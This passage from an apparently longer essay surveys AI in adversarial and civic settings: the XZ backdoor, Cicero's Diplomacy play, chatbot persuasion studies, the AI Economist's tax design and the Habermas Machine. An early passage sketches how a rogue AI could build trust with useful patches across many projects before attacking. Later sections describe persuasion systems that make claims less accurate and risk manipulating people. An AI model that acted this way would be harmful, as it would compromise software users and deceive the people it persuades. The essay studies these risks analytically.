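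The XZ attackers spent almost two and a half years on the project, and their precautions against detection led to their discovery. Freund told Oxide and Friends that the half-second delay came from the way the backdoor disguised the names it was searching for, and that with less disguise he probably wouldn't have noticed anything. So the defences that the attackers avoided still helped to expose them, because avoiding them caused a noticeable delay.

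Making attacks harder or more expensive works best against criminals who want a profit and can choose another victim. It works less well against a government that wants access to one particular network, and even less well against a rogue AI that needs to succeed only once and has nothing better to do with its time. Przymus and Durieux warn that automation could simplify attacks like the one on XZ, which until now have been complex and resource-intensive. An AI could contribute useful patches to thousands of projects at once and choose later which to attack, whereas a person can earn the trust of only a few projects in two and a half years.

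## Negotiation and persuasion in Diplomacy and in chatbot experiments

Negotiators and persuaders succeed only if another person agrees, whereas a guard, a proof or an anomaly detector can work without anyone's consent. An AI that negotiates or persuades therefore needs some knowledge of how people respond, though experiments suggest that it often needs less than one might expect. Cicero, a program that plays Diplomacy, a board game about alliances, predicts people's moves from records of past games. Chatbots change political opinions mainly by supplying many facts, and detailed information about the listener makes them only slightly more persuasive.

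Suppose a woman and a man have to agree on how to split £12, and they get nothing if they fail. He can refuse any offer she makes, so no offer guarantees her anything. A worst-case calculation is useful in two-player poker, but here it gives the same result for a fair offer and an insulting one. She has to estimate what he will accept. If she thinks there is a 90% chance he will accept £6 and a 20% chance he will accept £1, her expected share is £5.40 if she offers £6 and £2.20 if she offers £1.

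### Strong play that doesn't suit human partners

In Diplomacy, seven players control European powers on the eve of the First World War and compete for 34 supply centres. A player who holds 18 wins. Each turn, the players negotiate in private and then submit their orders at the same time, and nobody has to keep a promise. One player's army can support another's attack, but the support counts only if it exactly matches the attack, so two allies who misunderstand each other about the target will both fail.

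In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) trained a program called DORA to play a version of Diplomacy without messages, using only games against itself. In a two-player variant, where nobody needs an ally, DORA scored 78% against top human players after a correction for luck, even though they could practise against it as often as they liked.

In the seven-player game, equally good players would each score about 14.3%. One copy of DORA scored 11.0% against six copies of SearchBot, an earlier program based on human games, while one copy of SearchBot scored 1.1% against six copies of DORA. So DORA played very well among copies of itself but slightly below average against programs that played more like humans.

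The likely reason is that self-play settles on conventions that, like driving on the left, work only if everybody follows them. Even two versions of DORA that started from different random numbers couldn't work together, and each scored less than 8% when it played alone among six copies of the other. Human data largely solved the problem. A program that Bakhtin and colleagues trained first on human games and then through self-play scored 36.3% against six SearchBots.

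Pluribus needed no human games to beat professionals at six-player poker, perhaps because poker offers few chances to cooperate. Human data is even more important when a program has to converse. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022) points out that programs that learned to talk only by playing with each other would almost certainly not end up speaking English.

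### How Cicero chooses its moves and messages

Researchers at Meta built Cicero to play the full game of Diplomacy, including exchanging messages with other players. Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues describe how it combines a planner with a language model in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (2022). They had records of 125,261 online games, about 40,000 of which contained a total of almost 13 million messages.

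Cicero first predicts what the other players will do. A model that imitates human players looks at the board and at Cicero's conversation with a player, and gives each set of orders a probability. Cicero then adjusts these probabilities, because people also tend to do what is good for them:

new probability ∝ imitation probability × e^(value / λ).

The value is how well the orders would turn out for that player, and λ determines how much Cicero relies on imitation. Suppose the imitation model gives England an 80% chance of holding its position and a 20% chance of attacking, and attacking is worth 1 point more to England. The predicted chance of an attack is then 22% if λ is 10, 40% if λ is 1, and 97% if λ is 0.2. Since the value of an attack depends on what the other players do, Cicero repeats the calculation many times and averages the predictions.

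Messages affect the plan by changing the imitation model's probabilities. In one test position, Cicero, playing France, offered to end a fight with England. When England agreed, Cicero predicted an 85% chance that England would retreat, and pulled back its own forces. When England refused, Cicero predicted an attack and attacked first. In a third version, England agreed on condition that Cicero move two armies away from the coast. Cicero withdrew its fleet but kept the armies where they were, because moving them would have left it too vulnerable. Cicero has no separate lie detector, but it gives a promise less weight when the player would gain by breaking it.

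Next, Cicero chooses the orders that do best against the moves it predicts from the other players, with a small preference for orders that match its earlier messages. Before writing to another player, it also picks orders that the player might plausibly give and that would help Cicero. The language model receives these along with Cicero's own orders and writes a message that fits both. Experts judged 93% of these messages consistent with Cicero's plan, compared with 76% from a version of the model that was given neither the plan nor the board.

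Several filters then remove bad messages. One rejects nonsense, another rejects messages that contradict the plan, and a third estimates how a message would change everyone's play and rejects it if Cicero would end up worse off. The third filter helps keep Cicero from warning a neighbour that it is about to invade. Cicero is mostly honest because its messages match its plan when it writes them, but it makes a new plan after every message, and the new plan can be different.

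In 2022, Cicero played 40 games in an online league whose members did not know one of them was a program. Its average score was 25.8%, compared with 12.4% for its 82 opponents. It ranked in the top 10% of those who played more than one game and came first in a tournament with 21 participants.

The board, the legal orders and the scoring never changed, and almost all the conversation was about them. Cicero's model of the other players was also narrow. It predicted only how a message would affect orders in the current turn, not whether a broken promise would lose Cicero an ally ten turns later. Cicero also couldn't plan to ask a question or reveal a secret at a useful moment. But its language model had learned English from internet text before it was trained on any Diplomacy messages, so Cicero's knowledge was not strictly confined to the game.

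### Winning by talking or by tactics

A player can win at Diplomacy by persuading people or by choosing good moves. Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, tried to separate the two. They ran 24 games with two to four people in each, and copies of Cicero took the other seats. Cicero won 20 games. It had 99 of the 168 seats, so it would have won about 14 if all players had been equally good.

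To measure persuasion, researchers asked human players to enter their planned orders before each round of negotiation. A player counted as persuaded if they then made a move that somebody had suggested and that wasn't in their original plan. Human players succeeded in 21.1% of their attempts to persuade other humans, and Cicero succeeded in 10.9% of its attempts. These figures come from software that interprets the messages. About a fifth of the cases it counted as persuasion were wrong, and it missed more than a quarter of the real ones.

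Wongkamjan and colleagues also had copies of Cicero play each other in 180 games in which only three of the seven players could send messages. Players sending the most useful kind of message gained 0.2 more supply centres than those sending random messages from old games, a difference that could easily have been chance. By comparison, playing France instead of Russia gained a player 2.8 centres. This test is weaker evidence about games with people, since copies of Cicero already predict one another well and may have little to discuss.

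Both tests suggest that Cicero won mostly by tactics rather than persuasion. But its tactics depended on predicting people, so it still needed a model of what human players usually do.

The players in these games knew that some of their opponents were programs, and by the end they were good at telling which. They marked 273 of their messages to Cicero as lies and 45 of their messages to each other, although they sent Cicero only a little more than twice as many messages. They also suspected lies in 14.4% of Cicero's messages and 7.1% of humans' messages, even though Cicero broke its commitments less often than they did. Some of Cicero's weakness at persuasion may therefore have come from distrust of machines rather than from what it wrote.

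### Facts and personal details

Opinion change is easier to study than an alliance because researchers can measure a person's opinion before and after a conversation. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, measured it in 76,977 British adults, using 19 language models and 707 political issues. Each participant rated a political statement from 0 to 100, talked for about nine minutes on average with a chatbot that tried to move them towards a particular side, and rated the statement again. In a typical version of the experiment, participants ended up 9.4 points closer to that side than people who hadn't had a persuasive conversation. When the researchers contacted some of them a month later, between 36% and 42% of the effect remained.

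The researchers tested three ways of tailoring the conversation to the listener. In the simplest, the chatbot read the participant's initial rating and a short explanation of it. For the other two, they trained models on such information and details like age, gender and party. On average, tailoring added 0.43 points, and no method added more than 1 point.

Telling the chatbot to focus on facts and evidence added 2.3 points of persuasion, about five times as much. Each additional factual claim was associated with 0.3 more points. Some methods based on psychology, such as appealing to the listener's moral values, did worse than telling the chatbot to be as persuasive as possible.

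Who is listening can still matter even though tailoring has a small effect, because a chatbot with no personal data still reads the participant's replies and can answer his objections. A conversation with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model, and with GPT-4.5 the difference was 52%. Some of this advantage probably comes from responding to the person, and some from having time to present more facts. The experiment shows that giving the chatbot personal data about the listener adds little to what it can learn from talking to him.

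A better-known result seems to contradict this. In an experiment by Salvi and colleagues, published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2025, GPT-4 debated people after receiving demographic information about them. *LLM-Generated Ads* (2025) reports that it was more persuasive than a human opponent in about two-thirds of trials. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) reports 81.2% higher odds of persuasion, which is consistent because odds of 1.812 to 1 are a 64% chance. But it describes this as the benefit of personal data, while *LLM-Generated Ads* and *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) both describe a comparison with human debaters. That comparison can't show how much the data contributed, because GPT-4 also differs from a person in other ways.

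Personal data can also make a message less persuasive if the data is wrong. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) tested written appeals for charity. Messages tailored to the reader raised more money than generic ones in one of two studies. Messages tailored to the wrong kind of reader did worse than generic ones in both studies.

In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) ran four experiments during real campaigns. In three, they randomly assigned people to talk with a chatbot that supported one of the two leading candidates in the 2024 American presidential election or the 2025 Canadian or Polish election. The fourth concerned a Massachusetts vote on psychedelic drugs. The conversations lasted three to five rounds and changed people's preferences more than television-style adverts usually do. About a third of the effect remained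 more than a month later.

The participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025), so the effect didn't depend on hiding the AI's purpose. An accompanying commentary concluded that this kind of persuasion can exploit imbalances in the models' information and so spread more falsehoods for one side than the other, as one would expect if the persuasion depends largely on facts.

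A chatbot's claims need not be true to persuade people. In the 2025 British experiments, 62% of GPT-4o's claims were accurate when the researchers told it to concentrate on information, compared with 78% under other instructions. Accuracy may have fallen because a chatbot that has to produce 25 claims in nine minutes runs out of good ones. But a model told to make up evidence was no more persuasive than one given the ordinary instruction to use facts. David Rand, who worked on both the British and the election experiments, said in the Science News article *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* that lies aren't more compelling than truth.

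All these persuaders were general language models. None of the experiments tested a model that knew a topic well but knew almost nothing about people, so their success doesn't show that an AI confined to one subject could do the same. An AI that knew only about housing could perhaps supply 25 facts about rents, but it would have to word them so that people find them clear and relevant, and the only known way to learn that is from a great deal of human writing.

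### Debaters, canvassers and the speed of typing

In a later set of experiments, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI with skilled human persuaders, who could win up to £1,000. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* analysed 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people.

| Persuader | Experience and preparation | Average change in opinion (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Members of the public | None required | 4.7 |
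| Professional canvassers | Typically about 10,000 conversations in their careers | 6.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | Three hours of practice | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | About eight hours of paid research | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | About eight more hours, with the AI as a model | 9.7 |
| AI | Instructions to use facts | About 13 |

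The coaching tool let the debaters practise against the AI, see how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the listener, and read what the AI would have written at any point. They made about 50% more factual claims than before, but their improvement in persuasion was small enough to be due to chance, and the AI still beat them.

The AI lost its lead and only matched the coached debaters when the researchers made it write at human length and speed. A debater took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI without these limits produced 294 words in less than a second. With them, its factual claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in how persuasive they were.

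That is strong evidence that volume matters, but it doesn't completely separate the effect of facts from other effects. Listeners also felt less understood by the slower AI and enjoyed the conversation less, although their ratings of its arguments and of how much they had learned fell by nearly twice as much. Listeners also couldn't judge whether the facts were right. How strongly they felt that a persuader had made things up was almost unrelated to how many of its claims were false.

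In September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, the researchers contacted the participants again. Among those who answered, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of the human persuaders was no longer detectable. A campaign seeking lasting change would probably have to talk to people repeatedly, which may be difficult because most people aren't paid to discuss politics with a chatbot.

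Facts seem to matter less for what people do. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), chatbots asked 14,779 British adults to support real petitions. To count as signing, people had to enter their names and email addresses on a separate website. A persuasive conversation raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first study and 19.7 in the second.

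The models and instructions that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. Focusing on facts about the issue worked well for changing opinions but ranked last of eight strategies for gaining signatures, at 16.2 points. The best strategy, at 23.7 points, let the chatbot combine all the others, such as arousing emotion, helping the person plan when to act, and asking for a small commitment before a larger one. The chatbots changed opinions mainly among people who didn't yet support a petition, and gained signatures mainly from people who already did. Existing supporters don't need many facts about the petition, but they may need a reason to sign it now.

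This weakens the idea that knowledge of the topic is enough. The most successful strategy relied on general knowledge about what moves people to act. But even the worst strategy had a large effect, so much of the effect may have come from getting people to spend seven minutes thinking about the petition. Donations gave a similar result. In the 2026 comparison with experts, Hackenburg and colleagues gave participants £1 that they could keep or donate to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral conversation, the AI, which described what a donation would achieve, raised 21p more per person, and canvassers from a firm that had spent seven years raising money for the charity raised 7p more. About four and a half months later, when participants faced a new decision, neither effect was detectable.

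### Testing messages and keeping what works

The narrowest persuasion programs have no model of why a message works. Suppose a charity writes ten subject lines for an email, and a program tracks the percentage of people who open each version and sends the successful ones more often. Those ten percentages would be its only model of people. It wouldn't need to process English, and it could choose between the subject lines with the kind of algorithm that a bank might use to choose between payment checks.

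Such a program needs many people and quick results. If 5% of people open one version and 6% open another, the charity has to send each version to about 8,000 people for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A large charity can do that easily, but a diplomat negotiating a single treaty can't test opening offers this way. The program can also choose only from messages that somebody has written.

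A language model can write a list of possible replies for a separate program to choose from. In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues trained a scoring program on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how much each reply would change the listener's opinion. At every turn, the chatbot produced at least 12 possible replies and sent the one with the highest score. This added 2.3 points to the persuasive effect of two open models. The smaller one, with 8 billion parameters, became about as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Training the same models to copy 9,000 successful conversations, without selecting replies by score, did not make them significantly more persuasive.

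The scoring program was less narrow than the email counter, since it was a version of GPT-4o and judged each reply in the context of the conversation. Its gains were much smaller with the best commercial models, at about 0.6 points, possibly because those models write such similar replies that choosing among them makes little difference.

Selecting by score also made the open models' claims 2.2 percentage points less accurate. Kumar and Garrabrant had warned that an AI with a good model of its reviewers might learn to make bad designs look good. A system that only tests and selects can go wrong in the same way. It will repeat a false claim if people respond to it, even if it has no representation of truth, belief or deceit. Keeping a detailed theory of minds out of an AI therefore doesn't prevent manipulation if its builders reward it for changing what people think.

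### When people resist or bargain back

Facts are less useful to a persuader when they would lead the listener to a conclusion the persuader doesn't want. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes a game built around this problem, in which a persuader wants a target to choose proposal A out of three. The target doesn't know everything about the proposals and at first prefers C. Two particular facts would make it switch to A, but if it learns all the facts, it will choose B. The persuader has to find out what the target knows and wants, and then reveal only the facts that would lead it to choose A.

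In the first experiment, the target was a simple program that answered questions truthfully, volunteered nothing and ignored rhetoric. The persuaders were people or o3, an OpenAI model from April 2025. When persuaders could see what the target knew and wanted, o3 succeeded 65% of the time and people 22%. When they had to ask, o3 succeeded only 6% of the time, slightly less than it might have by revealing facts at random, while people succeeded 29% of the time. People asked more questions than o3 and revealed about half as many facts. Personal information had added less than half a point in the political experiments, but here o3 rarely succeeded unless it was given that information.

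Moore and colleagues then replaced the program with people who played the same role. When persuaders couldn't see what the target knew and wanted, o3 succeeded 51% of the time and human persuaders 34%. There were only about 44 games for each, so that difference could be chance, but o3's improvement from 6% with the program is too large to be. People may have volunteered information that the program did not reveal, or they may have responded to o3's rhetoric. In a third experiment, the targets judged the proposals by their own values, and o3 again did better than human persuaders.

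A persuader can do well with a shallow model of people who are cooperative and have little reason to guard against persuasion. It needs a better model of someone who conceals what he wants and judges each fact by his own interests, as professional buyers, trade negotiators and criminals are more likely to do than survey participants. Newer AI models may be better than o3 at asking before they speak, but the political experiments can't show this, because saying too much rarely hurts a persuader in them.

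The listeners in those experiments also couldn't ask for anything in return. In a negotiation, the other side makes its own offers, which may depend on who it thinks it is dealing with. In *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri, 2026), 2,234 people played a game in which three players divide 12 points and any two can make a deal without the third. The screen labelled each opponent as a human or an AI, but all the players were human.

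In mixed groups, players with the AI label earned about 18% less than those with the human label. When human-labelled players faced one opponent with each label, their opening offers gave an average of 3.3 points to the supposed human and 2.4 to the supposed AI. AI-labelled players were part of the final deal in 83.5% of rounds, compared with 88.2% for the others, but most of their loss came from worse terms in the deals they joined. The gap was about the same when the instructions described the AI as acting for a human, and it didn't clearly shrink over ten rounds with the same partners.

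An AI negotiator could learn about this penalty from a table of past deals without knowing whether people expect machines to accept less or care less about treating them fairly. But the best response depends on the reason. The AI might do better by refusing a few low offers if people expect it to give in, but if they don't think it deserves a fair share, refusing may only lead them to make a deal with someone else.

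## AI tools for tax design and group deliberation

Unlike a negotiator, a government can set a rule without the consent of everyone it affects, but those people can still respond, for instance by earning less, hiding income or voting for someone else. Researchers have built AI tools for two parts of rule-making. The AI Economist designs income taxes in a simulated economy, and the Habermas Machine drafts statements that a divided group can accept. Both do well within limits their designers chose.

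### When a new tax changes what people report

Suppose a government plans an annual charge of $2,000 on everyone with an income above $50,000. Last year's records show 1,000 people just over $50,000, so the charge should raise $2 million from them. But a woman who earns $51,000 would keep only $49,000 after paying it, so she would be better off earning exactly $50,000. She can take unpaid leave, ask for her bonus in January instead of December, or leave some cash from a weekend job unreported. If 600 of the 1,000 people report $50,000 or less, the charge raises only $0.8 million. The government might collect more with a $1,000 charge, which would raise $0.85 million if only 150 people avoided it.

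The records were accurate, but they described how people behave when nothing happens at $50,000. Economists call this the Lucas critique. People choose what to do partly in response to policy, so a pattern in old data may disappear once a government acts on it. In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), Robert Lucas complained that his fellow economists had turned an obvious fallacy into a cornerstone of policy. They had seen that prices and wages rise faster in a boom, and inferred that permanent inflation would produce a permanent boom. But once people expect inflation, they allow for it when they agree wages and prices, and the boom ends.

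More data of the same kind doesn't solve the problem. Next year's records would show people clustered at $50,000, but a forecast based on them would be wrong again if the government moved the threshold to $45,000. A forecaster needs to know something that the policy doesn't change, such as how much people want to keep their money and how much effort they will make to keep it. That is a human model, though it could be a small one. Listing all the ways of avoiding the charge is harder.

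### How the AI Economist learns

In *The AI Economist*, Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2022) trained a program to set taxes while simulated taxpayers responded to each one. Their main economy is a game called Gather-Trade-Build, in which four or ten workers walk around a map, collect wood and stone, trade them and build houses. A house earns its builder between 10 and 30 coins, depending on her skill, and every action takes effort. At the start of each of the game's ten tax years, the program, called the "planner", sets the tax rates for seven income brackets. It has data on what the workers own and trade, but not on how skilled they are. The game then divides the revenue equally among the workers.

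The workers and the planner are neural networks that learn by trial and error. The workers learn to earn as much as they can after tax for as little effort as possible. The planner learns to set the tax rates that lead to the best result for the whole economy after the workers respond.

This kind of learning is unstable, because each side's best behaviour changes as the other side learns. A worker who faces an 80% tax before she has learned to build a house may find that working isn't worth the effort and stop. The planner then learns from an economy in which nobody works. Zheng and colleagues therefore phased in first the penalty for effort and then taxes, and let the workers practise under random tax rates before the planner began to learn.

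One measure of success was equality multiplied by productivity. Productivity is the total number of coins, and equality runs from 0, when one worker has everything, to 1, when all have the same. With two workers, equality is 1 minus the difference between them divided by their total. If they have 30 and 10 coins, the score is 0.5 × 40 = 20. If they have 12 each, it is 1 × 24 = 24. The planner would choose the second economy, although it produces 40% less and leaves only one worker better off. Many voters would disagree, and the simulation cannot show who is right. The other measure was the workers' average wellbeing, with more weight on the poorer ones.

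### The gain over a standard formula

The planner's strongest competitor was a formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez. At each level of income, it sets the tax on an extra coin at

rate = (1 − G) / (1 − G + αe).

G is the importance society gives to people above that income, and α depends on how many people earn about that much and how many earn more. The elasticity, e, measures how strongly people cut their income when they keep less of each extra coin. For example, if G is 0.4 and α is 2, an elasticity of 0.87 gives a rate of 26%, while an elasticity of 3 gives 9%.

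In a simple economy where everyone makes one decision, the planner learned almost the same rates as the formula, which is known to be optimal there. In Gather-Trade-Build with four workers, the planner beat the formula by 12% on equality times productivity and by 8% on weighted wellbeing. With ten workers, the gains were 8.6% and 2%. Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2020) reported a 16% gain on equality times productivity in an earlier paper with the same title.

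The formula does worse because it assumes that one worker's response to a tax doesn't affect the others. In one version of the game, only the most skilled builder earned enough to reach the second-highest bracket. When the planner raised the rate in that bracket, the builder bought less wood and stone, their prices fell, and the poorest workers earned less even though they didn't pay that rate. The usual way of estimating elasticity from past incomes gave about 0.87, but the formula worked best with about 3. Zheng and colleagues used that value in their comparison, so the planner's advantage didn't come from a poor estimate of elasticity.

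### How simulated workers gamed the taxes

Workers with high incomes learned to avoid tax without being programmed to. They earned a lot in one year and little in another, so that more of their income fell into brackets with low rates.

Suppose the rate is 50% on the first 100 coins a year and 20% on the rest. A worker who earns 150 coins in each of two years pays 60 coins each year, or 120 in total. If she earns 250 in one year and 50 in the other, she pays 80 and 25, or 105 in total, which saves her 15 coins on the same total income. This works only if the rate falls at some point as income rises, and the workers didn't do it under a schedule based on American federal taxes, where the rate always rises. The more the workers shifted income between years, the more revenue the planner lost, but it still collected more than the other tax systems.

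Zheng and colleagues argue that their method escapes the Lucas critique because the taxpayers adapt to every policy the planner tries. This is true of the responses the game allows. A worker can choose from 50 actions, such as moving up, building a house or offering three coins for a piece of wood, but she can't hide income, move abroad, hire an accountant or campaign against the planner. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that the advantage of the learned taxes depends on people having no responses outside the modelled actions and on the chosen measure of welfare.

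A simulation of this kind might predict that the 600 people in the $50,000 example would move their bonuses to January, but the AI Economist could not predict that they would hide their weekend earnings, because it doesn't include hiding as an action. A programmer could add it, along with the chance of getting caught, but somebody would first have to think of it. The AI Economist is a closed game, like poker, and both can mislead when the real contest allows more moves.

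### A trial with human taxpayers

Zheng and colleagues also tested the taxes on people in 2020. They recruited Americans online, put them in groups of four and paid them according to how well they did in a simplified version of the game that had no trading. The researchers used one tax schedule that had worked well with simulated workers. They didn't retrain it for people, but they divided the income limits of the brackets by three because people produced much less than the simulated workers.

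On equality times productivity, the learned schedule did about as well as Saez's formula, so it had lost most or all of its advantage. It beat every alternative on the measure that gives extra weight to poorer players. This is encouraging for a schedule developed without human players, but the groups were small and the results varied widely.

Some of the variation came from behaviour that the simulated workers had not shown. People blocked others from reaching wood and stone, and found ways to trap them in corners. The rules of the simulation allowed workers to obstruct each other, but the self-interested programs had learned to play differently from people, perhaps partly because they could profit by trading with their neighbours.

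The rates might also fail for political reasons. In *Deep mechanism design*, a review of economic rules designed by AI, Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues (2025) point out that the original study produced rates above 50% at every level of income and as high as 80% on lower incomes. They doubt that voters would accept such rates. Voter approval had no effect on the planner's choice of rates, because the simulated workers couldn't vote.

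### Redistribution rules chosen by vote

Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022), in *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI*, made winning players' votes the AI's goal. In their game, four players receive coins in each of ten rounds and decide how many to put into a common fund. The fund grows by 60%, and a rule then divides it among the players. If the rule divides it equally, a player gets back only 0.4 of a coin for each coin contributed, and so earns more by contributing nothing and taking a share of what the others put in.

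Suppose one player has 10 coins and contributes 5, while the other three have 2 each and contribute everything. The fund grows from 11 coins to 17.6. There are several familiar ways to divide it:

| Rule | Rich player receives | Each poorer player receives |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| In proportion to coins contributed | 8.0 | 3.2 |
| In proportion to the fraction of one's coins contributed | 2.5 | 5.0 |

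The last rule rewards the poorer players for giving all they had, but the rich player gets back only half of what she put in. If she stops contributing, the fund loses its largest source of money.

Koster and colleagues first recorded people playing the game and trained neural networks to imitate their contributions and votes. An AI then searched for the rule that would win the most votes from these imitation players. New groups of people played under the AI's rule and a rival rule, then voted on which to use in another round with real money. Each rule's chance of being used equaled its share of the vote, so nobody could gain by voting against their real preference.

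The AI's rule won 66% of votes against equal shares, 61% against payment in proportion to the number of coins players contributed, and 55% against payment in proportion to the fraction of their coins they contributed. It resembled the last of these, except that it paid almost nothing to anyone who contributed less than about half of their coins. It also won 63% against human referees who had practised for about an hour and earned £2 for each vote. But when inequality was greatest, players had no clear preference between the AI's rule and its closest rival.

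The researchers also trained an AI with perfectly self-interested players in place of the imitation humans. When players started with unequal amounts, its rule paid mostly the three poorer players, who were a majority. The rich player soon stopped contributing, which left everybody worse off. People preferred the rule based on human data by 57% to 43%. When all players started with the same amount, there was no real difference between the two rules. So the AI needed a model of humans, but only of how they contribute and vote in this one game.

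This approach has its own version of the Lucas critique, because the imitation players learn from people who played under old rules, and people may behave differently under the new one. Tacchetti and colleagues describe a remedy in which researchers let people play under the latest rule, retrain the imitation players on the results, design a better rule and start again. The first rule was random, but after about seven rounds this process produced a rule more popular than strong alternatives designed by people.

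But people who know their behaviour will shape the final rule may try to influence it. A rich player could refuse to contribute during the trials so that the AI learns to offer her more. Tacchetti and colleagues say the process is not guaranteed to withstand manipulation.

### How the Habermas Machine drafts a statement

The Habermas Machine tries to find words that people with different opinions can all endorse. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, named it after Jürgen Habermas, a philosopher who argued that rational people would reach agreement if they could deliberate under ideal conditions. The system works as a mediator who talks to each person privately:

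1. About five people each write a short paragraph on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. A language model reads the paragraphs and writes 16 possible group statements.
3. A second model predicts how each person would rank the 16 statements, based on what that person wrote.
4. The system combines the predicted rankings and picks a winner. It repeats the process to produce several winners, which the people then rank themselves.
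5. Each person criticises the statement that came top. The system writes new statements that take the criticisms into account, and the people rank those too.

The second model learned from the rankings of earlier participants. It gives every statement a score for each person, and its training assumes that someone will prefer statement A to statement B with probability

e^a / (e^a + e^b),

where a and b are the two scores. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, there is a 73% chance that this person prefers A. Ordering the scores gives the predicted ranking.

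Combining the rankings can be hard because, whichever statement the group picks, a majority may prefer another one. Suppose nine people rank three statements. Four prefer A, then B, then C. Three prefer B, then C, then A, and two prefer C, then A, then B. A beats B by 6 to 3, B beats C by 7 to 2, and C beats A by 5 to 4.

The Habermas Machine uses the Schulze method, which also counts indirect wins and scores a chain of wins by the weakest win in it. C beats A directly with 5 votes, but A beats B with 6 and B beats C with 7, so A has a chain to C with a strength of 6. Because 6 is more than 5, A wins. The method also prevents similar statements from splitting the vote, which is useful because a language model asked for 16 statements will probably write some that are nearly the same.

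### The trial against human mediators

Tessler and colleagues compared the system with human mediators in 75 groups of six people. They picked one member of each group at random as the mediator, trained that person to write group statements, and offered a generous bonus for every statement the group preferred. The groups preferred the AI's statement to the human's 56% of the time.

The AI's statements were longer, averaging 126 words compared with 105, but people still endorsed them more strongly after a correction for length. However, the human mediators were not professionals, and neither they nor the AI revised their statements in response to criticism, so the result shows only that the AI was somewhat better than a motivated amateur at writing one statement.

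Criticism improved the AI's statements. In three larger experiments, people preferred the revised statement to the first one between 64% and 68% of the time. The revised statements also gave more weight to minority opinions. The minority made up 29% of a group on average, and its opinions had a weight of 29% in the first statement and 36% in the revised one.

People's views also moved closer together. In one experiment, the share of groups in which everyone took the same side rose from 23% to 39%. Groups whose members only read and rated each other's opinions didn't converge. Groups with a human mediator also seemed to converge when they preferred the human's statement, so this kind of mediation may cause the convergence, rather than the AI in particular.

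In the spring of 2023, Tessler and colleagues held a virtual citizens' assembly with a representative sample of 200 people from Britain. Over three weekly sessions, the groups discussed the same nine questions, and opinion shifted in a consistent direction on five of them. For example, the share who wanted to reduce the number of people in prison rose from 60% to 75%, while opinions on Brexit didn't change. An AI that rewrites people's opinions could push those people towards its own views, as the persuasion experiments suggest, but the researchers found no sign that slanted statements had caused these shifts.

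The system's human model only predicts how a person will rank some statements about one question. But like Cicero, it relies on language models already trained on general text, so its knowledge isn't confined to one domain.

### What the tools leave to people

Someone has to turn a political problem into a task these systems can do, then turn the result into a decision people obey.

| Job | AI Economist | Habermas Machine |
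|---|---|---|
| Choosing the question | Researchers chose income tax and fixed the seven brackets | Researchers chose questions and removed those likely to provoke offensive comments |
| Setting the goal | Researchers chose how to weigh equality against output | Researchers chose to aim for the widest endorsement |
| Winning consent | A legislature would have to pass the rates | Group members can reject a statement, but outsiders have no say |
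| Enforcement | The game collects every coin that workers owe | The statement doesn't bind anyone |
| Preventing capture | The workers have no way to lobby or bribe the planner | Organisers have to choose a balanced group that will take part in good faith |

The goal of the Habermas Machine is disputed. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises an objection by Volpe, who argues that Habermas himself didn't want deliberation to aim at consensus. A group that has to agree may settle on something vague and leave its real dispute unaddressed. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026), a follow-up essay on the system, replies in effect that common ground can consist more modestly of things people accept for the purposes of a conversation, even if they don't deeply believe them. A statement could then set out exactly where the group disagrees, and the members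 could vote on those points or negotiate them.

Capture is a more practical worry. The Habermas Machine doesn't check facts or keep a discussion on topic, so a group with false beliefs may get a well-written statement of them. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) notes that the system doesn't inform participants and that people still need to oversee the process. Because revised statements give dissenters extra weight, someone who knew how the system worked could also exaggerate their objections. In a discussion of planning rules, for example, a housebuilder's employee might gain by complaining loudly about a first draft that he could live with. Participants in the trial had little reason to do this, since nothing depended on the result.

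A faster mediator also doesn't give people more time. *Habermolt* (2026) points out that participants must still read, write and come back as the discussion develops. If each of a city's 100,000 adults spent an hour on one question, the total would be 100,000 hours, however quickly the AI wrote its statements.

### From experiments to public policy

There is much less evidence from real government than from experiments. In June 2025, Tacchetti and colleagues said that research on AI-designed economic rules was largely at the proof-of-concept stage and that such rules weren't ready for use, especially on sensitive matters such as redistribution. Zheng and colleagues had said the same of the taxes their AI designed, and Koster and colleagues rejected "AI government" and favoured leaving policy decisions to elected people.

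Tools for deliberation seem closer to practical use, because a bad draft does less damage than a bad tax and people can reject it. The 2026 essay suggests that systems like the Habermas Machine could improve informal discussions online or contribute to formal policymaking. But *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation* also says that researchers have done relatively little to test how well language models support deliberation. The 2023 assembly left out the expert testimony and fact-finding that a citizens' assembly normally includes, and no government had to act on what it said.

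### Is governing open-ended throughout?

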